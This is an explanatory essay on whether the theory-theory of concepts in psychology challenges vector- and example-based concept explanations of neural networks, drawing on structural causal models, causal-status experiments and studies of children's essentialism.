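# The theory-theory of concepts as a challenge to vector-based explanations of neural networks

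## What "concept" means in psychology and in neural network explanation

The theory-theory of concepts, also called the knowledge-based view, is the idea in cognitive psychology that a concept such as BIRD or FLU depends on what people know about how the features of its members cause and explain one another. (Psychologists write the names of concepts in capitals.) Rival theories treat a concept as a summary of typical features or as a store of remembered cases. The dispute now also matters for explaining artificial neural networks, where researchers often use "concept" to mean a direction in the space of a network's internal values, or a set of example inputs. If the theory-theory is right, explanations based on these may leave out much of what a concept is.

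Flu is a convenient test case because its causal story is short and most people know it. A virus infects someone, and the infection causes a fever and a cough. A person who knows this understands more than the fact that the virus, fever and cough tend to occur together. She expects cough syrup to quiet the cough but not affect the infection, and a drug that stops the virus to help with both symptoms. If something else causes someone's fever and cough, she will not call it flu, however well the symptoms match.

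### Concepts in the head

Cognitive scientists generally agree that a concept is a mental representation but agree on little else, as Rips, Smith and Medin acknowledge in *Concepts and Categories* (2012). They are clearer about what concepts are for. People use concepts to categorise, as when a nurse decides that a patient has flu. Categorising supports inference, since the nurse can then predict things she has not observed, such as that the patient may infect others. It also supports learning, because an odd case can change the concept. In an example from Rips and colleagues, a flashlight with a built-in siren may lead someone to wonder whether phones could have sirens too. Concepts also combine. A trout flashlight is presumably a flashlight for catching trout, not one with a trout painted on it. Similarly, a flu jab prevents flu, while a flu season is when it spreads. A list of flu symptoms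 does not supply either of those readings. Rips and colleagues warn that studying only one of these functions can give a misleading picture of how concepts work, which is relevant to explanation methods that test only categorisation.

The theory-theory is mainly contrasted with two families of theory that explain categorisation by similarity. In the prototype view, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, people store a summary of a category's characteristic features and classify a new item by its resemblance to that summary. In the exemplar view, people store individual cases, so a doctor classifies a new patient as having flu because she resembles earlier flu patients. Both views have good experimental support. Rosch and Mervis found that people rate an item as more typical the more characteristic features it has. Exemplar models also explain why people notice that small birds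 sing more than large ones, a correlation that a single averaged bird cannot represent. But a model of either kind can classify patients without storing any information about why fever and cough occur together.

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe a choice between concepts as bundles of features and concepts that embody mental theories. They also distinguish two models of conceptual structure, a distinction that matters for explaining networks. In the Containment Model, a complex concept literally has other concepts as parts, so nobody could think FLU without also thinking VIRUS. In the Inferential Model, FLU has a privileged link to VIRUS, usually a disposition to infer one from the other, and a person can think of flu without thinking of the virus. A theory-theorist can adopt either model. On the inferential one, though, the causal knowledge would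 show in how the thinker moves from flu to other thoughts, and someone who inspected the representation of flu by itself would not find it.

### Concepts in a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which computes a number called its activation. Suppose a hospital trains a network to read admission notes and predict which patients will need a bed. If one layer has 500 units, each note produces 500 activations there, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. A direction is a vector in that space, and moving along it changes the 500 numbers in fixed proportions.

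To find out whether the layer carries information about flu, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. A linear probe computes the score ⟨w, z⟩ + β, where z is the point for a given note, w is a vector of 500 weights, ⟨w, z⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries and β is a constant. The probe classifies the note as flu when the score is above zero. The vector w is then the direction that stands for flu, and notes further along it get higher scores. If the probe does well on notes it was not trained on, the layer carries the information. However, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, repeat the standard caution that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so the probe may detect a correlation that the network never uses.

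Researchers in this field therefore use "concept" in quite a thin sense. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a concept as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. They split the model into a part that maps inputs to activations and a part that maps activations to predictions. An extractor then estimates the concept from the activations. The linear probe with its threshold is one such extractor, and they show that TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) uses this form. One of their main tests for a set of concepts is completeness, meaning how well someone could recover the model's outputs from the concepts alone.

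Suppose two doctors sort the hospital's notes identically, but one thinks a virus causes the fever and the cough, and the other blames cold air. By Kůr and colleagues' definition, the doctors share one concept because their sorting is the same function. A theory-theorist would say they have two concepts, citing their different expectations of what an antiviral drug would do. The framework allows a concept's representation to have many dimensions and to hold more than presence or absence, but the definition does not require any of this content to be causal.

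The looseness is common in the literature. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed papers from 2017 to July 2023 and found that authors define the term in very different ways. They quote one definition on which a concept "can be any abstraction", and then sort the field's concepts into four types. Their own illustrations come from a bird classifier, but the types carry over to the hospital:

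- A symbolic concept is an attribute that people define in advance, such as "cough", usually with labels to show which notes have it.
- An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of similar samples that the network forms by itself. It might turn out to contain elderly patients with high fevers.
- A prototype is a training sample or a part of one, for example an actual note about an actual flu patient.
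- A textual concept is a piece of a written description of the class, such as "a sudden fever with a dry cough", which a model stores as a numerical embedding.

The word "prototype" may confuse readers from psychology. In psychology, a prototype is a summary that need not match any case a person has met. In this survey, it is a real case or part of one, which makes it closer to an exemplar. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining models of tabular data, conflates the two. It cites Rosch for the claim that people classify objects by comparing them with a mental centroid, and concludes that users without a technical background should get representative cases from the data. That may be good advice about presentation, but the paper takes the similarity-based side of an old argument in psychology without saying so.

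Poeta and colleagues also list three kinds of explanation from these methods: the relation of a concept to an output class, the association of a concept with a unit inside the network, and a visualisation of a concept in terms of input features. A rule in the first group may mention several concepts, but it relates them to the class rather than to each other. None of the three kinds is meant to show that one concept causes another, which is the relation that matters most to a theory-theorist.

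### Writing down that the virus causes the cough

Ordinary probability has no way to write that relation down. It can express how likely the virus is given a cough, and how likely a cough is given the virus, but both describe the same dependence. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the point with diseases and symptoms: their joint distribution does not tell anyone whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. His remedy is the structural causal model (SCM), a graph of causes together with one equation for each variable. A toy version for flu, with invented numbers, has three equations:

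V = e₁

F = 2V + e₂

C = 10V + e₃

V is 1 for an infected person and 0 for anyone else, F is the fever in degrees above normal, and C is the number of coughs per hour. The e terms, often called noise, cover everything the model doesn't explain, such as a hot room or a smoker's throat. Let e₂ average 0 and e₃ average 1, and let the three noise terms be independent.

Each equation describes how the left-hand side gets its value. Algebraically, we could rearrange the last one as V = (C − e₃)/10, which might suggest that coughing causes the infection, so the graph fixes the direction with arrows from V to F and from V to C. Pearl stresses that the bold assumptions are in the missing arrows. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, but leaving out the arrow between fever and cough assumes that neither influences the other.

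An intervention, which Pearl writes with a *do*, sets a variable from outside the model. The intervention do(C = 0) replaces the equation for C with the constant 0 and leaves the other equations alone. This is roughly what a perfect cough suppressant does, and V and F don't change. The intervention do(V = 0) replaces the first equation instead. Average coughing is then 1 an hour, compared with 11 under do(V = 1), so the infection raises coughing by an average of 10 coughs an hour.

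Now take fever and cough by themselves. If half the people in a waiting room have the virus, the feverish ones will cough more. The covariance of F and C is 2 × 10 × 0.25 = 5, where 0.25 is the variance of V. Yet bringing the fever down would leave the cough unchanged, because V is a confounder, a common cause of both. Among infected people alone the association disappears. (Ibuprofen only approximates do(F = 0). It works by blocking the synthesis of a signalling molecule, prostaglandin E2, as Bin, Prescott and colleagues explain in *An airway-to-brain sensory pathway mediates influenza-induced sickness* (2023), and it relieves more of the sickness than the fever.)

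A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. According to *Buying Time*, a review of incubation periods, the immune response mediates the onset of symptoms after infection with a respiratory virus. Adding it to the graph for flu replaces the arrow from V to F with a chain from virus to immune response to fever. A mediator, like a confounder, is associated with both the cause and the effect, so Pearl argues that no purely statistical definition of a confounder can work. Someone who mistook the immune response for a confounder, and compared infected and uninfected people with the same level of immune response, would find no effect of the virus on fever in this model, even though the virus caused all of the rise in temperature. People can know that flu causes fever and have only a vague idea of the steps between. Specialists are still revising their account of those steps, and Bin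 and colleagues traced part of the sickness to a nerve pathway from the airway to the brain.

The *do* questions so far have been about averages, but a structural counterfactual is about one actual case. It describes what would have happened under an intervention if all the noise terms had kept their actual values. For example, suppose an infected patient has a fever of 2.5 degrees above normal and coughs 14 times an hour, and we want to know whether she would have coughed without the virus. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the answer by a three-step procedure.

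1. Abduction: work out the noise from what happened. Here e₂ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and e₃ = 14 − 10 = 4.
2. Action: intervene in the model, here with do(V = 0).
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations with the noise from the first step. Her fever would have been 0.5 and her cough 4.

She would still have coughed four times an hour, well above the average of 1 under the same intervention, perhaps because she smokes. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that leaving out a step changes the question. Without the action step, the procedure only draws conclusions from evidence, as when a cough makes infection more probable. If abduction is left out, the result is the intervention's effect on the population rather than on this patient. The answer also depends heavily on the exact equations and on how the noise enters them, which researchers seldom know.

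Pearl took the term "structural" from the structural equation models of mid-century econometrics, and it distinguishes one reading of "what if" from another. Many people, if asked what would have been true had the patient not been coughing, would say that she would not have had flu, reasoning back from the missing effect to a missing cause. The structural reading does not allow this. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the structural approach as keeping the background conditions of the actual case and changing the causal laws, so the patient without a cough still has the virus.

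### The challenge

A theory-theorist holds that the concept FLU includes the fact that the virus causes the cough. It is hard to see how a direction could represent that fact. The probe's vector w is a list of 500 weights that yields a high score for notes about flu. A researcher who retrained the probe on the same notes and labels would get the same vector whether the virus caused the cough, the cough somehow caused the infection, or cold air caused both. An example set, the collection of inputs that defines a concept for an explanation method, has a similar problem. A thousand flu notes show fever and cough occurring together. A physician who reads them attributes these symptoms to the virus because she already knew about it.

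This challenges vector-based explanations but does not yet refute them. Some of the notes may state that a virus caused the cough, and a network trained on a lot of text has seen many such sentences. Its causal knowledge might also be stored in the weights that turn one activation into the next, much as the Inferential Model would suggest. In that case, the mistake would be extracting a single vector and calling it the concept.

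The causal structure of flu, a person's or a network's knowledge of that structure, and the causal process that produces the network's output are three different things. Deleting "cough" from an admission note changes the network's input but not the patient. Some researchers use such edits to measure a causal concept effect, the average change in a model's output when an intervention changes a concept in the input. This measurement provides causal knowledge about the network, but not necessarily about flu.

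Some defend directions and example sets, others think that vectors can hold theories, and others would rather measure causal effects. They disagree on three questions. The first is how much a direction or an example set can capture of a category whose members belong together because of their causes. The second is what a causal graph over the concepts would add to a list of separate effects. The third is whether networks have the kind of concepts that the theory-theory describes. If they do not, an explanation that leaves out the causes of flu may still describe the network faithfully.

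## The theory-theory: why a list of features does not make a concept

The standard argument for the theory-theory comes from *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), in which Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin attacked the idea that a concept is a list of typical features. Their subject was conceptual coherence, or whatever makes the members of a category belong together. Otters form a coherent category, but nothing about a feature list rules out incoherent ones. Daniel Weiskopf's survey of the debate, *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples such as the things on the left side of his desk and the things that are either electrons or clown wigs.

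### Why similarity is not enough

Similarity alone does not explain why otters belong together, because, as Murphy and Medin pointed out, any two things are similar in endless ways. A plum and a lawnmower both take up space, for example, and neither can hear. To say that two otters are more alike than a plum and a lawnmower, we have to decide which properties count.

We also have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a doctor has seen a flu patient with a fever and a cough and compares two new patients with her. Ben has the same virus but only a runny nose. Cara has a fever and a cough, but something else caused them. If each shared feature adds its weight to a similarity score, the scores are

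Ben: w(virus)

Cara: w(fever) + w(cough)

Ben is the closer match if and only if w(virus) is greater than w(fever) + w(cough). Someone who is free to choose the weights can get either result, so similarity by itself doesn't predict which patient the doctor will group with the first.

Once somebody has sorted the patients into those with flu and those without, the weights could come from experience. A feature could get a high weight if it is common among flu patients and rare among everyone else. For a linear probe, the labels on the hospital's notes provide this sorting. But this doesn't explain why anyone would sort patients by flu rather than by the day of the week they arrived.

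Rosch had suggested that some of this sorting comes from the world itself, because features cluster. Things with feathers usually have wings and beaks too. Murphy and Medin replied that there are too many correlations for this to help. An admission form with 40 yes-or-no entries has 780 pairs of entries that might be correlated, and 9,880 triples. Nobody can keep track of them all, so something must direct attention to a few.

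People's existing beliefs seem to strongly influence which patterns they notice. Loren and Jean Chapman (1967) showed students drawings paired at random with descriptions of the patients said to have made them. The students reported that suspicious patients drew strange eyes, which was plausible but not true of the drawings they saw. People also overlook real patterns. They notice that small birds sing more than large ones, but Marsh and Ahn (2006), in *The Role of Causal Status versus Inter-Feature Links in Feature Weighting*, call sensitivity to correlated features notoriously hard to obtain in studies of concept learning.

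Murphy and Medin concluded that background theories determine which features are relevant, how much weight each gets and which correlations are worth noticing. On this account, classifying a thing often means explaining it. Their best-known example is a man at a party who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. The other guests will probably decide that he is drunk. Their mental list of what drunk people do is unlikely to include "jumps into pools fully clothed", and he may not resemble any drunk they have met. But drinking weakens judgement, which would explain the jump. If a child had been drowning in the pool, the guests would explain the jump as a rescue attempt and think him sober.

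A defender of feature lists can accept all of this. The guests use their knowledge of alcohol as evidence that the man belongs to a category, and evidence can come from anywhere. A broken window is a reason to suspect a burglar, but that doesn't make windows part of the concept BURGLAR. The pool example shows that people use theories when they classify, but not yet that the theory is part of the concept.

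The philosopher Eric Margolis objects to the notion of coherence itself. He thinks Murphy and Medin treated several questions as one: what makes a concept useful and informative, what makes it refer to the things it does, what makes a set of objects a single category, and what makes concepts combine in one way and not another. He argues that for each question, either there is no general answer or comparing concepts to theories helps little. Reference is a good example. Someone who thinks cold air causes flu has a false theory but is still talking about flu, so his theory can't be what fixes the reference of his word.

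It is fair to complain that Murphy and Medin wanted one idea to explain too much. But whether the idea is useful is at least partly an empirical question, because psychologists can test whether knowledge makes some features matter more than others and some categories easier to learn.

### Experiments with adults

In *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization*, Lance Rips (1989) asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, a size about midway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza that people thought possible. They tended to say that the object was more likely to be a pizza but more similar to a quarter. The natural explanation is that people know the US Mint makes quarters to a fixed size, while a cook can make a pizza as small as she likes.

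This is good evidence against raw resemblance but weaker evidence for theories. Suppose quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.01, and pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3. (I have rounded one figure and invented the others.) The object is 200 standard deviations from the average quarter and only 3 from the average pizza, so a classifier that stored averages and spreads would choose the pizza without knowing how coins are made. The result is also less robust than its fame suggests. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the task in 1994, the two judgements differed only if participants had to think aloud. People can apparently reason from what they know about coins, but they don't always do so.

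Spread does not explain the results of Medin and Edward Shoben's *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (1988). Bananas and boomerangs are both typically curved, yet participants judged a straight banana to be a better example of a banana than a straight boomerang was of a boomerang. This is probably because a boomerang's curve helps it fly back, while a banana's curve does little for the banana. Medin and Shoben also found that people judge grey hair to be more like white hair than black hair, but grey clouds to be more like black clouds than white ones. No single scale of similarity between colours gives both answers, but knowing about ageing and rain does, because hair goes grey and then white as people age, and dark clouds bring rain.

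A model could store a separate weight for curvature in each category, but if nearly all bananas and nearly all boomerangs are curved, counting the curved ones won't give the two categories different weights.

Knowledge also affects learning. Murphy and Paul Allopenna (1994), in *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept Learning*, gave people pairs of made-up categories to learn from lists of features. In the coherent version the features fitted together. A vehicle, for example, was made in Norway, was white and heavily insulated, had treads and drove on glaciers. In the neutral version the features had no common theme. People learned the coherent categories much faster. In related studies that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people free to sort the items as they liked put members of a coherent category together even when the items shared only one feature. To do this, they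 had to work out that a vehicle with treads and a vehicle with thick insulation might both be for driving on ice.

It isn't clear that they used causal knowledge to do it. Glaciers, insulation and Norway are all associated with cold, and a person who had just seen these ideas together often might learn the category faster too. To separate causal knowledge from association, an experimenter has to hold the features constant and vary what people believe about their causes.

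Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues studied the causal-status effect, people's tendency to give more weight to a feature that causes other features than to the features it causes. In one study, people learned about an imaginary animal, the Rooban, that tends to eat sweet fruits, which tends to give it sticky feet, which tend to let it climb trees. Of the animals missing just one of these features, participants thought the one that didn't eat sweet fruits was the least likely to be a Rooban and the one that couldn't climb trees was the most likely.

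The effect is also relevant to Ben and Cara. In a task that Weiskopf reports, people learned about an example in which one cause produced two effects. They then saw two more examples, one with the same cause but different effects and one with the same effects but a different cause. Most people grouped the original with the example that shared its cause, even though the two differed in most of their features. In terms of the earlier scores, they behaved as though w(virus) was greater than w(fever) + w(cough).

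Researchers disagree about how strong the causal-status effect is. The psychologist Bob Rehder found that people care more about whether an item's features fit the category's causal links, and in some of his experiments the effect disappeared. Marsh and Ahn suspected that his wording had influenced the results. Rehder's participants learned, for example, that some Kehoe ants have blood very high in iron sulfate, which makes their immune systems hyperactive, which thickens their blood, which makes them build nests quickly. Rehder described an ant without one of these features as having "normal" blood or a "normal" immune system, and participants might have taken that to mean normal for a Kehoe ant. Marsh and Ahn tested 36 Yale undergraduates with the old wording and 36 with a new one, in which an ant without a feature had the opposite, such as very low iron sulfate. In the table, higher ratings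 mean participants thought the ant was more likely to be a Kehoe ant.

| Features of the ant | Mean rating, "opposite" wording | Mean rating, "normal" wording |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 91.3 | 85.3 |
| All but the fourth (fast nest-building) | 68.9 | 51.7 |
| All but the third (thick blood) | 60.4 | 47.9 |
| All but the second (hyperactive immune system) | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| All but the first (high iron sulfate) | 50.8 | 45.8 |
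| None | 7.1 | 71.0 |

With the new wording, lacking the first cause lowered an ant's rating by about 40 points and lacking the last effect lowered it by about 22, with the other two features in order between them. The old wording produced no such order. It also led people to rate an ant with none of the features higher than every ant with one, two or three of them, which is hard to explain unless they took "normal" as a good sign.

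The new wording also has a weakness, since an ant with thin blood and an underactive immune system sounds like a member of another species. That could explain the very low rating in the bottom row, but it doesn't obviously explain the order of the rows above it. A more serious limit is that causes do not always outweigh their effects. When three features each caused a fourth, an ant that lacked the common effect got a mean rating of 60.3, and ants that lacked one of its causes got between 59.6 and 67.9, so the shape of the causal graph matters too.

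These experiments support the theory-theory more than the pool example did, because participants saw the features laid out and still judged membership by what caused what. However, participants had learned only a handful of causal claims, and whether those amount to a theory depends on what a theory is.

### What makes something a theory

In 1989 Frank Keil, one of the main proponents of the theory-theory, called the question of what counts as a theory "the single most important problem for future research". Murphy and Medin had counted almost any mental explanation as a theory. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff give the most demanding answer in *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997), which sets conditions on how a theory is built, what it does and how it changes.

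- Structure. A theory is abstract, so it describes things in a different vocabulary from the one used for the evidence: "virus" is not a word for anything a patient can see or feel. It is coherent, because it connects those hidden things systematically with the evidence. It usually describes causes. It is also committed to the reality of what it describes, and so supports counterfactuals, such as that this patient would have had no fever if she had not caught the virus.
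- Function. People use a theory to predict things it was not designed to cover, to decide which observations are relevant, and to explain. A theory of flu might suggest keeping patients apart, although nobody devised it for that purpose.
- Change. People collect evidence, meet counterexamples, dismiss some of them as noise, patch the theory and eventually replace it.

The history of flu illustrates the last of these. In 1892 the German bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer announced that a bacterium caused the disease. During the pandemic of 1918 many laboratories failed to find it in their patients, and some blamed their own technique. In 1933 researchers in London isolated a flu virus from human patients. The bacterium is still called *Haemophilus influenzae*, although it does not cause influenza.

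What ordinary people know about flu meets some of these conditions fairly well. It refers to a hidden cause and supports predictions about medicines. It meets the condition on change less well, since most of us took the existence of the virus on trust and have never tested the idea. Weiskopf reports the more general objection that scientists revise their theories with the help of teachers, institutions and shared rules about evidence, so a child who changes her mind may not be doing what scientists do. Gopnik and Meltzoff can reply that revising beliefs in the light of evidence is the core of science and that the institutions came later. The results on Roobans and ants don't depend on who is right, because participants in those studies had no chance to revise anything.

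### In theories, defined by theories, or theories themselves

People who accept the theory-theory can mean quite different things by it. The weak claim is that concepts are parts of theories. If someone believes that a virus causes flu, the concept FLU is part of that belief, much as "electron" is a term in physics. Weiskopf calls this scarcely controversial. Anyone who thinks people have mental theories should accept it, including a prototype theorist.

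The strong claim is that a concept's role in a theory makes it the concept it is. Susan Carey, whose research on how children understand biology did much to start the theory-theory, wrote in 1985 that "concepts must be identified by the roles they play in theories." On this view, the doctor who blames a virus and the doctor who blames cold air have different concepts.

Keil went further and proposed that most concepts are themselves partial theories. FLU would then contain the claims about viruses and coughs. If those claims are beliefs, FLU would contain the belief that flu causes coughing. But beliefs are made of concepts, so that belief would also contain FLU. Weiskopf suggests that a small theory could instead be a causal graph, whose parts are features and arrows rather than beliefs. A concept could then contain the graph without containing anything that contains the concept.

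The experiments provide little evidence for choosing between these claims. The participants who cared most about whether a Rooban ate sweet fruit might have had a concept made of causal links, or a simple label for Roobans and some beliefs about them. So the experiments don't settle the choice between the Containment Model and the Inferential Model either.

### Changing theories, pet fish and the Higgs boson

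The strong claim makes concepts unstable. If Pfeiffer's theory made his concept FLU what it was, then doctors who accepted that a virus causes flu had a different concept. When one of them said that Pfeiffer had been wrong about flu, she would not have been using his concept, so she would not strictly have been disagreeing with him. She also could not have said in her own terms which belief she had given up. Philosophers call this the holism objection, because it arises when a concept's identity depends on a whole network of other concepts. It also applies to the idea that concepts are small theories, but not to the weak claim.

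Gopnik and Meltzoff accept the consequence, at least for young children, and Carey's findings give them some support. Carey told four-year-olds that a person has an organ called a spleen, and they inferred that dogs and bees have spleens too. They rarely made the inference from dogs or bees to people. By the age of ten, children no longer treated people as special in this way. A four-year-old's concept ANIMAL may therefore be different from an adult's, but she can still point out a dog, and an adult who tells her that it is asleep expects her to understand.

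Carey later divided a concept's content into its role in a person's thinking, which changes with the theory, and what it refers to, which can stay the same. On this view, Pfeiffer and his successors disagreed about the same disease, although they reasoned about it differently. I find this the better reply, but it gives up part of the strong claim, because the theory no longer fully determines which concept someone has. Anyone who uses shared reference to explain how the adult and the child understand each other also has to show how it helps them do so.

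Compositionality causes a different problem. Many philosophers think that the meaning of a complex thought depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This would explain how people understand new phrases. PET FISH is the standard counterexample to the idea that theories combine this way. People think of pet fish as living in bowls and eating flakes, though most pets and most fish do neither. It isn't obvious how anyone could work out that pet fish live in bowls by combining a theory of pets with a theory of fish.

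Prototype theorists have the same trouble, since a guppy is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Theory-theorists arguably have less of it. Someone who knows that fish need water and that pets usually live with their owners could work out that a pet fish needs a container of water indoors. She would have to learn separately that pet fish are fed flakes, which suggests that this is knowledge about pet fish rather than something that combining the two concepts has to produce.

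In 1995 Rips proposed dividing each concept into two parts. One is a stable element, perhaps just a label, that combines with those of other concepts in the regular way. The other is a store of theories and typical features that people use to classify things and draw inferences. Others have suggested that people combine concepts mechanically only when they know nothing better about the result. Both proposals are reasonable, but if concepts combine through their labels and the theories are stored alongside, Rips's version looks a lot like the weak claim.

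People may also have concepts without having theories of them. A person can have the concept HIGGS BOSON from reading newspapers and know almost nothing about particle physics, have BILLIARDS and know only that it is a British game that looks like pool, or have FLU and know only that it is something people catch in winter. It would be odd to deny that these people have the concepts, since they can ask sensible questions about the things in question.

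Carey answers that theories belong to whole domains, not to single concepts. She estimated that an educated person who is not a scientist has about a dozen, covering subjects such as psychology, biology and economics. On this view, BILLIARDS doesn't need its own theory because it can be part of a larger one. Those who say that each concept is a small theory can't give this answer. They have to count very sketchy knowledge as a theory, and hope that people who know little about something also think about it shallowly.

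### How little people can explain

People know even less than the scope objection assumes, and they don't realise it. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil (2002) taught participants to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then asked them to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required them to know the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

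Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. The illusion is fairly specific to explanations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe it as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. It may arise because people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it, a possibility discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*.

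This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the concept ZIPPER is a theory of zippers, because most adults have the concept and use it without difficulty, yet most of them can't say how the slider makes the teeth lock. The objection is harder to dismiss because it comes partly from Keil, who had proposed that concepts are partial theories.

Keil kept the idea of intuitive theories. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) argues that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, which guide them when they build a fuller explanation on the spot. They fill the gaps by relying on others who know more. In *Explanation and Understanding*, Keil (2006) adds that people's sense of causal structure is often implicit, so they may rely on it without being able to put it into words.

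The adult experiments fit this modest picture. Participants who learned about Roobans heard that sweet fruit tends to cause sticky feet, but not how, and that was enough to change which animals they counted as Roobans. Someone who knows only that a virus causes the cough in flu can rank Ben above Cara in the same way. If a theory in this sense can consist of two or three causal links, people can have one despite the illusion of explanatory depth.

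But a theory that thin is also less of a rival to the feature list. A prototype theorist could add a few causal links between the features and keep most of her account. Keil's point about explanations built on the spot also creates a problem for the theory-theory. If someone works out how flu causes a fever only when a friend asks her, the explanation was not stored in her concept beforehand. And if she has to ask a doctor, part of what she relies on when she thinks about flu is in the doctor's head.

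## Hidden causes: essentialism experiments and causal models of categories

Someone who leaves the details of flu to her doctor may still think that flu patients have something inside them that makes them all ill in much the same way. Medin and Ortony (1989), in *Psychological essentialism*, built an account of concepts on beliefs like this. Psychological essentialism is the claim that people tend to represent a category as having a hidden property, or essence, that makes its members what they are and causes their visible features. The claim is about how people think, so it could be true even if nothing has an essence. Most biologists doubt that any single property makes an animal a tiger, but people may think of tigers as though one did.

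People can believe that a category has an essence without knowing what the essence is. Their concept can contain a blank, which psychologists call an essence placeholder, until someone finds out what belongs there. For example, doctors who had given up on Pfeiffer's bacterium as the cause of flu still thought of flu as one disease and went on looking for its cause. People can easily hold a belief with so little detail even if, as the illusion of explanatory depth shows, they understand less about how things work than they think.

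As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues explain, an essential property both determines what belongs to a category and causes its members' surface features. Many membership criteria do only the first. For example, a person's date of birth determines whether she is a Capricorn but does not cause her other traits. Evidence for essentialism therefore has to show both that people classify by a hidden property and that they think this property causes the features they see.

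### Raccoons, skunks and piggy banks

The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that essentialism is a by-product of modern science, from which people learned about genes and chromosomes. Young children know little about either, so studying them is a good way to test his idea.

In 1989 Frank Keil reported children's answers to two kinds of story. In one kind, the discovery stories, an animal turns out not to be what it looks like. One animal looks and acts like a horse but has the insides of a cow, and its parents and babies are cows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five-year-olds thought it was a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to think it was a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was. This story alone can't show whether those who answered "cow" relied on the insides, the parents or the babies, because all three supported that answer.

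The transformation stories change an animal's features but not its parentage. In the best-known one, someone dyes a raccoon to look like a skunk and operates on it so that it produces a skunk-like smell. Five-year-olds thought the raccoon had become a skunk. Seven-year-olds were more resistant to this idea, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure that an animal can't change its kind in this way. The effect was weaker for minerals and did not extend to artefacts. Children of all these ages accepted that a coffeepot becomes a bird feeder if someone rebuilds it as one, so the older ones were not just rejecting every change of kind.

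The five-year-olds may have considered more than looks. They denied that an operation could turn an animal into a plant, and they were less likely to say that an animal had become a different kind when it wore a costume than when its surface was permanently changed or its insides were changed. The raccoon had undergone an operation, so a five-year-old who thought that insides matter could reasonably have said that it was now a skunk.

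It is also unclear whether the older children believed in essences. Some of Keil's participants told him afterwards that parentage was important, and the raccoon still had raccoon parents. An essence is something an animal has now that causes its current features, whereas its parentage is a fact about its past. A nine-year-old who thinks that a raccoon is always a raccoon may believe in a hidden raccoon property, or she may believe only that an animal is the same kind as its parents.

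Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman studied what children infer from category membership. In *Categories and Induction in Young Children* (1986), they showed four-year-olds a tropical fish and a dolphin, and told them that the fish stays underwater to breathe while the dolphin comes up for air. The children then had to say how a shark breathes. The shark looked like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a fish. Over a series of these problems, the children gave the answer that matched the category about two-thirds of the time, compared with half expected from guessing. Children who heard neither fact did about as well as they would have by guessing.

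The effect does not depend on hearing the same word twice, because synonyms work just as well. This is evidence against the sceptical view that the children just added the word "fish" to the other similarities between the shark and the tropical fish. The effect also appears very early. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with a leaf, an insect shaped like a leaf and a small black insect, in which an experimenter calls both insects bugs. By 30 months, children infer that the two bugs share a new property, although the leaf-shaped one looks more like the leaf. Toddlers of 16 to 21 months who watch a toy dog bark or chew a bone will make a quite different-looking toy do the same if it has the same label. These children treat a label as a guide to what they can't see, but they might do so without thinking that one hidden property causes all the others.

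Gelman and Henry Wellman asked children directly about hidden parts in *Insides and Essences* (1991). Young children could distinguish things that look alike, such as a pig and a piggy bank, from things that have the same kind of insides. Four- and five-year-olds also judged that a dog without its blood and bones would no longer bark or eat dog food and would no longer be a dog, but that losing its fur would make little difference.

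This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dog without blood is dead, and children can doubt that a dead dog will bark without believing in essences. Another of Gelman and Wellman's studies avoids this problem. Four-year-olds heard about a calf that grew up among pigs and never saw another cow, and most of them said that it would moo. A newborn calf gives no visible sign that it will moo. The children seem to have assumed that the calf had something that would later make it moo, which is close to the second role of an essence.

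### Do the causes have to be essences?

Michael Strevens (2000), in *The essentialist aspect of naive theories*, accepts that children make these inferences. He argues that essentialism explains them because it attributes to the child a belief in causal laws that connect being a member of a category with looking and behaving in certain ways. For example, a child may believe that being a cow makes an animal moo. That belief is enough to predict that the calf among the pigs will moo, without reference to anything hidden inside cows. Strevens therefore thinks psychologists can explain the inferences with causal laws alone, without attributing to children a belief in essences.

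Ahn and colleagues replied that his proposal is too unconstrained. The law about mooing puts no limits on what being a cow might consist of. By itself, it does not explain why children treat a dog's blood as more important than its fur, or why they are more likely to think an operation changes what an animal is than a costume does. An essentialist can say that children expect the cause to be inside the animal and hard to change.

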